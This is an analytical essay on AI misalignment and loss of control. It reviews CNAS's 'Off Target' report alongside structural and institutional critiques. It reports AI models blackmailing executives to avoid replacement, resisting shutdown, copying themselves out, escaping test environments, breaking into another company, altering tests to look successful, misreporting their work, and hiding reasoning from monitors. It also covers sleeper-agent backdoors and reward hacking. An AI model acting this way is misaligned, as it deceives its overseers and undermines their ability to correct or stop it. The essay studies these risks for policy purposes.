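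Deliberate concealment requires more of a system. The arm and the coin-seeking agent had no concept of deception or of the goal they were meant to pursue. Language models learn from a vast body of human writing about plans, motives and lies, which gives them at least the general capacity for deception. To hide misalignment, a model would need an objective that its developers did not intend, some representation of the fact that they would object, the ability to tell when they might catch it, and a tendency to behave differently at those times. Researchers have found each of these separately, at least in part. There is less evidence that all four arise together in an ordinary model without a researcher's help.

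In the best-known experiment on hidden misalignment, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular trigger appears and then act harmfully. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the harmful behavior survived further safety training, including training designed to provoke it. The experiment shows that existing methods can miss a hidden objective and fail to remove it, but not how often one arises without deliberate training.

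Changes in training since late 2024 have made some of these faults more likely. Earlier models learned most of their abilities by predicting text, with lighter training afterward to improve their conversation. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task such as solving a math problem or writing a piece of code. It also rewards any trick that passes the grader's check without completing the task, and if graders penalize the tricks they notice, training favors the ones they miss. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models which learned to cheat also became more prone to sabotage, deception and cooperation with malicious users.

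OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated noticeably more than earlier models, but later releases from both companies were more capable and misbehaved less. Withers, Kim and Chiu conclude that developers' countermeasures sometimes keep pace with capability and sometimes lag behind.

### Three claimed differences from an ordinary defect

*Off Target* mainly argues that misalignment differs from unreliability in three ways: greater capability can make it worse, testing can fail to reveal it, and its errors add up and may resist correction. Ordinary defects also have each of these traits to some extent.

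Better training helps a system that is merely weak, but it can make a system with the wrong objective more dangerous. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them as it improves. Better technology can also make human errors more dangerous. If a clerk enters a hospital's coordinates in place of an ammunition depot's, a more accurate missile is more likely to hit the hospital. But a colleague can check the clerk's file, whereas the targeting system's error lies somewhere in its parameters, and its developers may not know about it when they decide to make the system more capable.

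**Visibility.** A misaligned system can do well in testing because its wrong objective happens to produce the right behavior there, as "go right" did. Faults in conventional software can also escape testing. The timing error in the Patriot battery at Dhahran grew with every hour the battery ran, so a short test would not have exposed it. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. But Volkswagen employees had put that software there, and investigators could find it. A neural network could acquire a similar rule without any engineer intending it, and no one could read the rule in its parameters.

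The difference matters most when interpreting a clean test result. Suppose that one model in ten is misaligned, and that a misaligned model misbehaves on 5% of prompts while an aligned one never does. A misaligned model will pass a 100-prompt test only about 0.6% of the time, so a clean result cuts the chance of misalignment from 10% to less than 0.1%. Now suppose that a misaligned model recognizes 80 of the 100 prompts as tests and behaves well on those. Only the other 20 prompts can reveal misalignment, so a misaligned model passes 36% of the time, and a clean result leaves the chance of misalignment at nearly 4%. If it recognizes all 100, the test provides no information and the chance is still 10%. More testing can find ordinary defects, but it works poorly when the system can tell a test from real use.

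A misaligned program errs in the same direction every time, whereas an unreliable logistics program might send one truck late and the next one early, so that its errors partly cancel. A badly set gauge also errs in one direction, and some ordinary machines also resist correction. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a faulty sensor led the flight software to push the nose down, and to do so again each time the pilots raised it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Yet that software could act only by moving the tail, and cutting power to the tail's motor disabled it. An AI agent with the wrong objective and access to email, code and passwords might look for another way to pursue that objective.

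The argument from persistence is the strongest of the three, because persistence depends on the ability to find new ways to reach the same goal, which conventional machinery lacks. But the evidence for it is the least developed. In tests, models have tried to copy themselves to outside systems without permission and have resisted being shut down, a tendency that was pronounced in xAI's Grok 4. Withers, Kim and Chiu call such behavior a precursor.

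They also describe a difficulty that may separate misalignment from other defects more clearly than any of the three, which is that correcting it in the obvious way can make it harder to find. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning sometimes includes a plan to cheat or deceive, which a monitor can catch. If developers penalize such reasoning in training, the model may learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. A government buyer who rejected every model with suspicious reasoning would encourage that.

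Reward hacking also differs from most ordinary faults in that permitting it can make it safer. When Anthropic's researchers told models during training that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but the habit no longer spread into sabotage or deception elsewhere. This is probably because the models had not learned to treat cheating as a transgression. Developers could then deal with the cheating through instructions when they deployed the model.

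### What the tests found

In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported on how leading models behaved when they were threatened with replacement or when their assigned goals conflicted with their company's instructions. They set up a simulated company in which the model could read employees' email and send its own. In one scenario the model learned of an executive's extramarital affair, which it could use to stop the company from decommissioning it. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail in this scenario and in others.

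Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. A real inbox seldom contains a motive, a secret and a means of delivering the threat, and Anthropic's researchers conceded that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many cues. A language model may also respond to an obvious plot by continuing the story. Some evidence supports this, since examples of misbehaving machines in the training data, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, appear to contribute to misalignment. Misbehavior has also been less severe in actual use than in experiments.

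Withers, Kim and Chiu reply that a failure in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits what a developer can promise about less contrived ones. They are right about assurance, because a company that has seen its model blackmail someone in a simulation cannot say that the model would never do so. The blackmail tests establish that the behavior is possible, but they give little evidence of how often it will happen. Car makers can use decades of accident records to work out how an artificial crash at a given speed relates to injuries on the road, but no such record connects a simulated inbox to a real one.

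Models' growing ability to recognize tests makes the results harder to interpret. In some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be undergoing a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. A model that recognizes a test might behave worse because it thinks the scenario is fiction and plays the villain, or better because it shows its examiners what they hope to see. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. This suggests that, at least for this model, recognizing a test improved its behavior and the ordinary results made it look safer than it was.

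Evidence from more realistic settings avoids the charge of being contrived but involves milder behavior. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that, in a nontrivial share of cases, its written reasoning contradicted what it told the user. The model invented facts and citations or claimed to have done things that its reasoning showed it had not. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task to appear successful, even when told not to.

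In 2026 outside evaluators found that cheating was common among leading AI models, as Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan summarize in CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, found that at least one in six of the models' apparent successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. In July the British government's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had either cheated or tried to. These results leave little doubt that specification gaming persists in the most capable systems. They are weaker evidence for the hidden and lasting objectives that would make misalignment a catastrophic risk, because a model can cheat on a task without having any further aim.

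### Where a wrong objective might become permanent

Two abilities worry Withers, Kim and Chiu most, because misalignment in a system that has them could be hard or impossible to reverse.

A model skilled at hacking could copy itself to a machine outside its operators' control and keep running there, which researchers call self-exfiltration. Operators normally correct a faulty model by retraining it or switching it off, but they can do neither to a copy they cannot reach. Whether a model could escape depends on its skill, its internet access and the strength of the defenses around it. In 2025, models lacked the skill to escape reasonably secure environments. *Off Target* predicts that military and intelligence agencies may face the problem first, since they are the most likely to run models with the strongest hacking abilities. But four months later OpenAI encountered a version of it when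 models in one of its tests escaped from an isolated environment, though they did so to cheat on the test, not to copy themselves.

A misaligned model that can do AI research could pass its wrong objective on to later models. Developers already use models to generate training data, write training code, shape rewards and help evaluate successors. In those roles, a misaligned model could favor data that reproduced its own tendencies, plant a hidden trigger or overlook warning signs in the next model. A faulty compiler, the program that turns source code into software, can similarly put the same fault into everything it builds. But AI models also become more capable with each generation, so a quirk that is harmless in today's model could matter much more in a stronger one.

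Armed forces have further reasons for concern because war produces situations that training did not anticipate, and an enemy will try to create more of them, so a flaw like the coin-seeking agent's is more likely to surface there. Developers also generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can call for withholding information, deceiving an enemy and using force. A model must learn to do these things only when authorized, which is harder than learning never to do them. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Defense Department nonetheless accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Its dispute with Anthropic early that year arose partly from disagreement over how reliable and how well aligned military models must be.

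### Where other taxonomies put misalignment

CNAS's 2024 table gives alignment unusually little space. In 2025, Google DeepMind divided AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which separates an AI system's errors from its pursuit of unintended goals. Some taxonomies of catastrophic risk also list "rogue AIs" separately from malicious use and organizational failure. Lawmakers and international bodies have mostly written about loss of control rather than misalignment.

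*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, compares many definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. Major American companies signed the code in July 2025, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, has a stricter definition. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a very broad one.

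| Source | Where misalignment or loss of control belongs | How the source describes it |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | Two separate lines among six technical issues | Technical failures that can escalate risks |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misalignment is one of four main categories | Distinct from misuse, mistakes and structural risks |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Loss of control is a systemic risk | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
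| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Loss of control is a type of scenario | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Pursuing unintended goals is one form of loss of control | Also includes breaking rules, evading shutdown and exceeding the intended scope |
| Stix and colleagues, 2025 | Misalignment is one of two triggers of loss of control | The other trigger is a "pure malfunction" |
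| CNAS, *Off Target*, 2026 | Misalignment is a problem separate from unreliability and from tampering | A system pursues objectives other than those intended |

The disagreement is partly about whether to classify by cause or by outcome. The robotic arm was misaligned, but its trainers could have switched it off at any moment, so nobody had lost control of it. If a software crash locked a bank's staff out of a trading program for an afternoon, they would lose control of it even though it had no wrong objective. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill blurs this difference because its wording would count the arm as a case of loss of control.

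Stix and colleagues give a reason not to put too much weight on misalignment as a category. They expect that society will eventually give AI systems enough access and authority that a trigger could cause a loss of control, a condition they call a "state of vulnerability". Misalignment could be the trigger, but so could a malfunction, and solving alignment would not prevent malfunctions. They therefore recommend limits that work whatever the cause. Operators should decide where a system may work, which tools it may use and what it may do with them, and should grant only the permissions the task requires.

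This is sound advice for containment, and much of *Off Target* is compatible with it. Limits on access would restrain a crashed program, a hijacked one and a misaligned one. But they also restrict what a system can do, and operators will want to loosen them as systems become more useful. An intelligence model is more useful with broader access to data, and a hacking model with a connection to the open internet. An agency can judge whether to loosen the limits only if it knows how the system behaves without them. The cause of a possible failure then matters, because a record of clean tests is decent evidence about malfunctions but poor evidence about a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

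### How much control people must lose

The definitions also differ on how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. Under the EU's wording, loss of control has arguably happened already. A user whose model cheats on a task has failed to direct it reliably, and a coding assistant recently wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Neither case meets the International AI Safety Report's standard, because people regained control easily.

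Stix and colleagues tried to settle the matter by reviewing how researchers describe loss of control. In 130 works, they found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were specific enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four ended in human extinction, and the rest included pandemics, infrastructure failures, a major war and a cybersecurity incident. From these they derived three degrees of loss of control.

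- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, which is the $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, as when humanity becomes extinct.

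Bounded loss of control roughly matches what CNAS calls a catastrophe, and strict loss of control matches its existential category. The scheme gives officials a vocabulary for small incidents that might otherwise cause panic or indifference. But its evidence is thin. The 12 scenarios range from $30 billion to $550 trillion in damage, so none is a deviation, although every loss of control that has actually occurred probably is one. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, which is how hard the harm is to interrupt, so their graph cannot show a brief event that does enormous damage or a minor one that nobody can stop. They present the graph as experimental and invite others to improve the method.

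The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, approaches loss of control through its warning signs. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the idea of "indications and warning" from intelligence work, where analysts watch for small signs that an attack is coming. The signs include concealing reasoning, evading shutdown, copying a model's parameters to outside servers, and goal misgeneralization, which means pursuing goals that worked in training but fail in new settings. The framework has five warning levels. At Level 0, nobody has observed any of the signs in research, testing or live use. The results from Sonnet 4.5 rule out Level 0, since the signs also include changing behavior in response to an evaluation. Ritika Verma, a co-author, explained in the institute's *Q&A* that the levels should help policymakers see when to pause,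 take stock and intervene before the risk grows.

### CNAS from one line to a whole paper

CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the growing attention to misalignment reflects what its researchers chose to write. Withers co-wrote the 2024 primer, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025) and *Off Target* (March 2026), so readers can follow the change across 21 months.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan and colleagues argue that the federal government should manage AI risks without heavy regulation by becoming more aware of new capabilities, changing policy faster and responding better to incidents. They fear that one major accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. They give misalignment no section of its own, though they mention loss of control in passing and call the control and interpretability of models unsolved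 technical problems. They propose an official definition of an AI incident that distinguishes attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures or misuse of AI that threaten infrastructure or national security. A model that deliberately worked against its operator would presumably count as a failure.

Egan and colleagues' staffing plan has the same emphasis. They ask for $59.2 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates advanced models, which had been getting about $10 million. The money would pay for 100 people, including ten specialists each in hacking, in biology and in Chinese Communist Party influence on models, along with 20 general evaluators and AI scientists. The plan has no post for alignment. They also want the government to prepare for mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities, but these measure what a model can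 do and may not reveal what it tends to do unprompted.

The treatment of whistleblowing by AI models shows how the analysis changed. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when prompts encouraged it to take initiative, would often try to report serious wrongdoing by its users to the police or journalists. Other companies' models turned out to do the same. Egan and colleagues cite the episode as a problem of incentives, because Anthropic's candor made its model look worse than its rivals'. Four months later, Withers, Kim and Chiu list inappropriate whistleblowing among the ways misalignment could appear in national security work.

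*Off Target* makes eight recommendations, including several that a general program for reliable software would probably lack. It recommends that CAISI add alignment to its focus areas, including models' capacity for strategic deception and covert communication. It also recommends that agencies run exercises in which a team plays a model working against its operators. The team would have the same access to email or code as the model and would try to do damage without setting off the safeguards. Developers should be able to prove how they trained a model without disclosing trade secrets, since examining the finished model may not reveal a hidden objective. Agencies should also consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one company's model can check another's. Two models with similar training might share blind spots, though, and *Off Target* accepts that buying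 from several companies gives up some economies of scale.

The remaining proposals, such as realistic test environments, support for outside evaluators and a reserve of technical experts with security clearances, would help with almost any fault in an AI system. Withers and his co-authors also want federal funding for basic alignment research, which the 2024 recommendations left out, because companies under competitive pressure will probably spend too little on it. That argument comes from the primer's fourth dimension, so even the case for a separate category relies partly on the conditions in which companies build AI.

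After the OpenAI models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Egan and Scanlon called the incident "a clear example of AI misalignment" in CNAS's commentary. They asked for mandatory incident reporting and for assurances that companies would not break antitrust law by working together on alignment. Their definition is wider than the one in *Off Target* because it includes systems that pursue an objective, even the right one, by means their operators never intended.

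In August, Jacob Stokes considered how human-level AI might change the balance between the United States and China. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways either country could gain or lose power, along with economic growth and new military capabilities. The page for CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project now divides the risks the project studies into dangerous capabilities, future misalignment or loss of control in AI agents, and systemic risks from competition with China.

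## The view that AI failures are failures of systems and institutions

Some researchers think that a separate category for misalignment draws attention to the wrong place. They argue that a model with a wrong objective can do only as much damage as its surroundings allow, and that people in companies, armies and regulatory agencies decide when to release it, what to connect it to and whether to check its work. The 2024 primer supports part of this argument, since most of the issues it covers concern organizations and how they use AI.

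### Causes before the last one

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the common division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories describe only the last step in a chain of causes, when a person abuses a system or the system misbehaves. Policy then focuses on punishing the culprit or engineering the system more carefully. Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked analysts to look at structure too, meaning the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful last step more likely.

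One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit, and more skilled engineers would have faced the same pressures.

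The case turned out to be more mixed than it looked when Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about it. In November 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the software had never recognized the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. These findings fit CNAS's claim that problems are most dangerous in combination better than they fit an account based on incentives alone.

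Structure can also cause harm when no AI system fails and nobody misuses one. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that some of its weapons would survive a first strike. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off. If a risk would not be much lower had one person behaved differently, its cause is probably structural.

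They wanted this perspective to complement the older categories, not replace them. One practical reason to keep the older categories is that they leave room for blame. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. A company that had skipped a test might therefore prefer to have its failure called structural.

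### Kilian's three categories

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute builds on this idea with a framework that sorts structural risks by what comes first in the causal chain.

- **Antecedent structural causes.** A pressure or custom comes first, and a dangerous AI system follows. A company might release a misaligned model before testing it thoroughly because a competitor was close behind.
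- **Antecedent AI system causes.** The technology comes first and changes what people can do or what they believe. Someone might use an AI system to design a biological weapon.
- **Deleterious feedback loops.** Each side's reaction gives the other a reason to go further. China's policy of merging civilian and military research increased American distrust, and the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions then created a black market and sped up China's own chip industry.

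Kilian classes the rushed release of a misaligned model as a structural risk, treating misalignment as the final step in a process that competition began. This explains why a company might sell a model it has barely tested, but not why a company that takes its time might also miss the problem, as standard safety evaluations missed the behavior of Anthropic's sleeper agents. Even if a government removed all competitive pressure, it would still need a way to detect hidden objectives.

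The framework is also very broad. Kilian notes that some researchers consider most AI risks inherently structural, and he admits that his categories have a chicken-and-egg problem, because each interaction sets off others. If nearly every risk is structural, the label does little to help an official choose among them. He proposes simulations to trace these feedback loops but doesn't measure their strength.

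In the MIT panel's survey, Saeri and colleagues report rough expert estimates of a 14% to 17% chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics and from governance failure over five years if nothing changes, close to the figure for misalignment. Five risks, including the centralization of power, stayed above 10% even with pragmatic mitigation, and the experts attributed much of this to structural causes such as economies of scale in computing. Misalignment was not among the five, so the panel expected it to respond somewhat better to practical effort. But the lower estimate assumes that companies and governments make that effort, and competition might discourage them.

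### Control without alignment

The most influential argument against treating misalignment as a special danger comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but took decades to do so. A year earlier, their essay *AI safety is not a model property* compared trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

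In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. A company trains a model, developers build products on it, people learn to use them, and organizations and laws adapt. Every stage takes time, and the last can take decades. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though its drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene.

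Their safety argument is separate from this economic one. They claim that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The methods include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and the tight permissions that Apollo Research also recommends, all of which are familiar from other industries.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order up to $2,000 of supplies a day from 40 approved suppliers, and an accountant reviews the orders every week. If training has given the agent an unintended preference for one supplier, it can misspend at most $14,000 before the review. The hospital can limit the loss this way without knowing what the agent's objective is or how it arose.

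Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, objected that Narayanan and Kapoor had neglected the possibility that AI systems could improve themselves. They answered that many limits on a system's power are external, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, rejects their claim that control needs no technical breakthroughs, and it calls for urgent progress on alignment.

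The journalist Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their optimism about risk. He thought AI was abnormal because its dangers could surprise even its developers, and that this justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied later in May 2026 that their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb attacks. It had never depended on slow adoption, they said, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganize a company before doing harm.

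Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously costly, but they work to some degree because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer resilience, which distributes defenses across society, though they concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for it. They object less to voluntary government testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

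This position is strongest on preparation, because stronger hospitals and better-defended networks help whatever the cause of an attack. It is weaker as a forecast that AI will remain controllable. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI are external "and should be", and they call their thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. If operators stop enforcing those limits, the prescription may still be good, but the prediction will be wrong.

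### What safety engineers mean by safe

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, object to the vocabulary of alignment itself. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms from safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning, a practice they call "safety revisionism".

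In conventional engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and engineers then show that a particular system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the everyday risk that people already accept. He thought that technical experts should measure risks but should not decide, in a democracy, which risks are acceptable.

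Engineers then turn such limits into requirements for equipment. A safety integrity level sets how often a protective function may fail when needed. The least demanding level allows between one failure in 100 and one in ten, and the most demanding allows no more than one in 10,000. A safety case is the argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirement for a specific use in a defined environment. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies use "safety case" for claims such as that a model will not "autonomously attempt to strategically undermine" safety measures, without giving a failure rate, defining "undermine" or specifying a use. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a specific design for specific conditions.

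They also argue that alignment differs from safety, since a system can harm people or property by doing exactly what its users intend. *Off Target* accepts the same distinction. A military buyer who takes an alignment score as proof of safety may therefore approve a system that is unreliable in the field.

The primer is consistent with this critique in giving alignment no priority over ordinary reliability, but it fits badly with Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that talk of an arms race with China lowers safety standards. Their examples of such talk include a 2023 Politico article by Hannah Kelley and Bill Drexel, the primer's co-author.

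Established methods would expose many weak claims, but they have difficulty with hidden objectives. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and for once in 10,000 they need about 30,000. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in trials as in service, but a model that recognizes tests may behave differently. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that nobody should put such a system in charge of anything critical until someone can test it properly. That is a good rule, but following it requires asking whether the system can tell a test from real use, a question that comes from research on misalignment.

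### Two statements from 2026

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) argues that AI "doesn't simply introduce a new category of risk" but also changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing nuclear, biological and cyber risks. The short post, published on August 21, is by Angela Kellett, who works in communications at the federation (FAS), and is about an 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute. It is less skeptical than its title suggests. Its argument agrees with the primer's interest in high-risk systems and does not exclude misalignment.

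*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, goes much further. p(Doom) is the probability a person assigns to AI destroying humanity. The essay's two writers, who disclaim any expertise in AI, spent much of their careers disputing apocalyptic claims by environmentalists. They wrote it after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They accept that AI could contribute to catastrophes but, like CNAS, think the debate has neglected these in favor of extinction. As an example, they cite a 2025 RAND study that rejected nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, although hundreds of millions of people might die.

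The essay calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply it both to a model that follows instructions to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores instructions not to hack a website. The term is ambiguous, since a model can serve its user while acting against its developer's intentions, but this can be fixed by specifying whose intentions are at issue, as *Off Target* does. The essay explains the Hugging Face case as the result of training that rewarded undetected cheating, after which the agents applied the same tactics elsewhere. The robotic arm learned its trick in the same way, so the dispute is more about the word and the size of the danger than about the mechanism.

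The writers also say that every high-profile incident has involved models in training or in tests of their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This is a fair warning against treating a laboratory result as a forecast. But a model that breaks into another company during a test has already done harm outside the laboratory. People could also excuse any future failure by saying the safeguards were not "reasonable", unless someone defines in advance which safeguards count.

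### Who decides what a system may touch

These critics mostly assume that people control an AI system's access to money, weapons and networks. One answer is that competition will lead people to grant too much access. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, said that the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put American forces at a disadvantage. Kilian expects intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly because they collect far more data than their analysts can read. If the hospital raised its agent's daily limit from $2,000 to $200,000 to keep up with a competitor, the possible weekly loss would rise from $14,000 to $1.4 million, even though the model and its flaw were unchanged.

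This answer is itself structural, and it divides the critics, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account gives a reason to expect people to loosen the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

The other answer is that an agent may exceed the access it was given. People set permissions, but software enforces them, and software has flaws. An agent that is good at finding flaws can reach more than its operators intended, and its reach may grow with its skill even if its permissions stay the same. The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 showed that this can happen. Such an agent is in the same position as a human attacker, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers need not wait for slow adoption. Their economic argument therefore does not apply here, and control without alignment depends on whether the defenses are better than the agent. The Breakthrough essay blames the Hugging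 Face break-in on a poorly secured test environment and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately disabled. That diagnosis is reasonable, but OpenAI's customers will have to secure the same kind of system, and almost all of them know less about its models than OpenAI does.

FAS acknowledges this possibility in *Converging Risks*, the report that Kellett's post promotes. According to the report, weak oversight of highly autonomous systems could turn the systems themselves into a threat.

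### What evidence would count

Individual incidents will rarely settle the question, since nearly all have several causes. Comparisons between companies would be more informative. Suppose ten companies each run the same two models on a million tasks a year and count the times an agent exceeds its permissions. If careful companies record about 2 cases and careless ones about 60, whichever model they use, the institutions explain most of the difference. If one model produces about 50 cases everywhere and the other about 2, the difference comes from how developers trained them. If the counts are high only when careless companies use the worse model, both matter, as CNAS would expect. Nobody has published figures like these, and companies have little reason to do so voluntarily.

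The institutional view would gain support if incidents became rarer as companies tightened permissions, even while models grew more capable. It would also gain support if companies under strict liability had fewer failures than lightly regulated ones running the same model, or if safety cases written for a specific use caught faults that general benchmarks miss.

The strongest evidence for a separate misalignment category would be an agent that left a well-secured environment during ordinary commercial use, with its safeguards on. Other evidence would be systems that passed rigorous engineering tests and then failed because they had behaved differently under test, or an agent that kept finding new routes to the same forbidden goal after its operators had blocked the old ones.

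Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after development. They still plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable of transforming whole fields, and they expect such moments to test their ideas much more severely.

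*Converging Risks* urges policymakers to ask whether evidence will arrive in time for them to change course. The clearest evidence that existing institutions cannot cope would be a disaster, so both sides benefit from reports of small failures and near misses, especially if the reports record which model was running, what access it had and which safeguards were on.

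## Whether failures start in the model, the operator or the surrounding system

Five of the eight issues that CNAS lists under integration concern people who work with machines, and two concern how parts of a system interact. The evidence for these issues comes from cockpits, missile batteries, hospitals and stock exchanges, where researchers have studied automation for decades. A different kind of failure appeared in 2026, when AI agents that developers were still testing broke into outside companies, with no operator between the agents' actions and the damage.

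### How people fail when they supervise a machine

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. A pharmacist might, for example, dispense ten times the right dose because the software printed it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI program. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make some staff rely too much on AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how far an air defense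 officer would rely on a program in combat.

Doctors have shown the same bias toward a language model. In a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians who saw sound suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who saw deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial was small, and a doctor working from a written case cannot examine the patient or order another test, so the gap may differ in a hospital.

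Operators can also trust a machine too little. If a control room alarm goes off falsely 20 times a week, the staff will start to silence it, even when the warning is real.

The lumberjack effect is named after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that varied how much of a task a machine took over. With more automation, people did routine work better and with less effort, but they coped worse when the machine failed and understood less of what was happening. These losses were most likely when the machine chose or carried out actions rather than only presenting information.

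An average error rate can conceal rare but costly failures. Suppose a power grid controller makes 10,000 decisions a year, ten of them in unusual conditions. Working by hand, she gets 200 ordinary decisions wrong, at a cost of $1,000 each, and two unusual ones, at $1 million each. A program then takes over and makes only ten ordinary errors, but it gets all ten unusual decisions wrong, and the controller catches only three of those because she is out of practice. The program looks like a success by error rate, since total errors fall from 202 to 17, but the cost rises from $2.2 million to about $7 million.

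The effect may be weaker among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it when experienced operators used a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Those operators train regularly for failures, but few office workers who use chatbots do.

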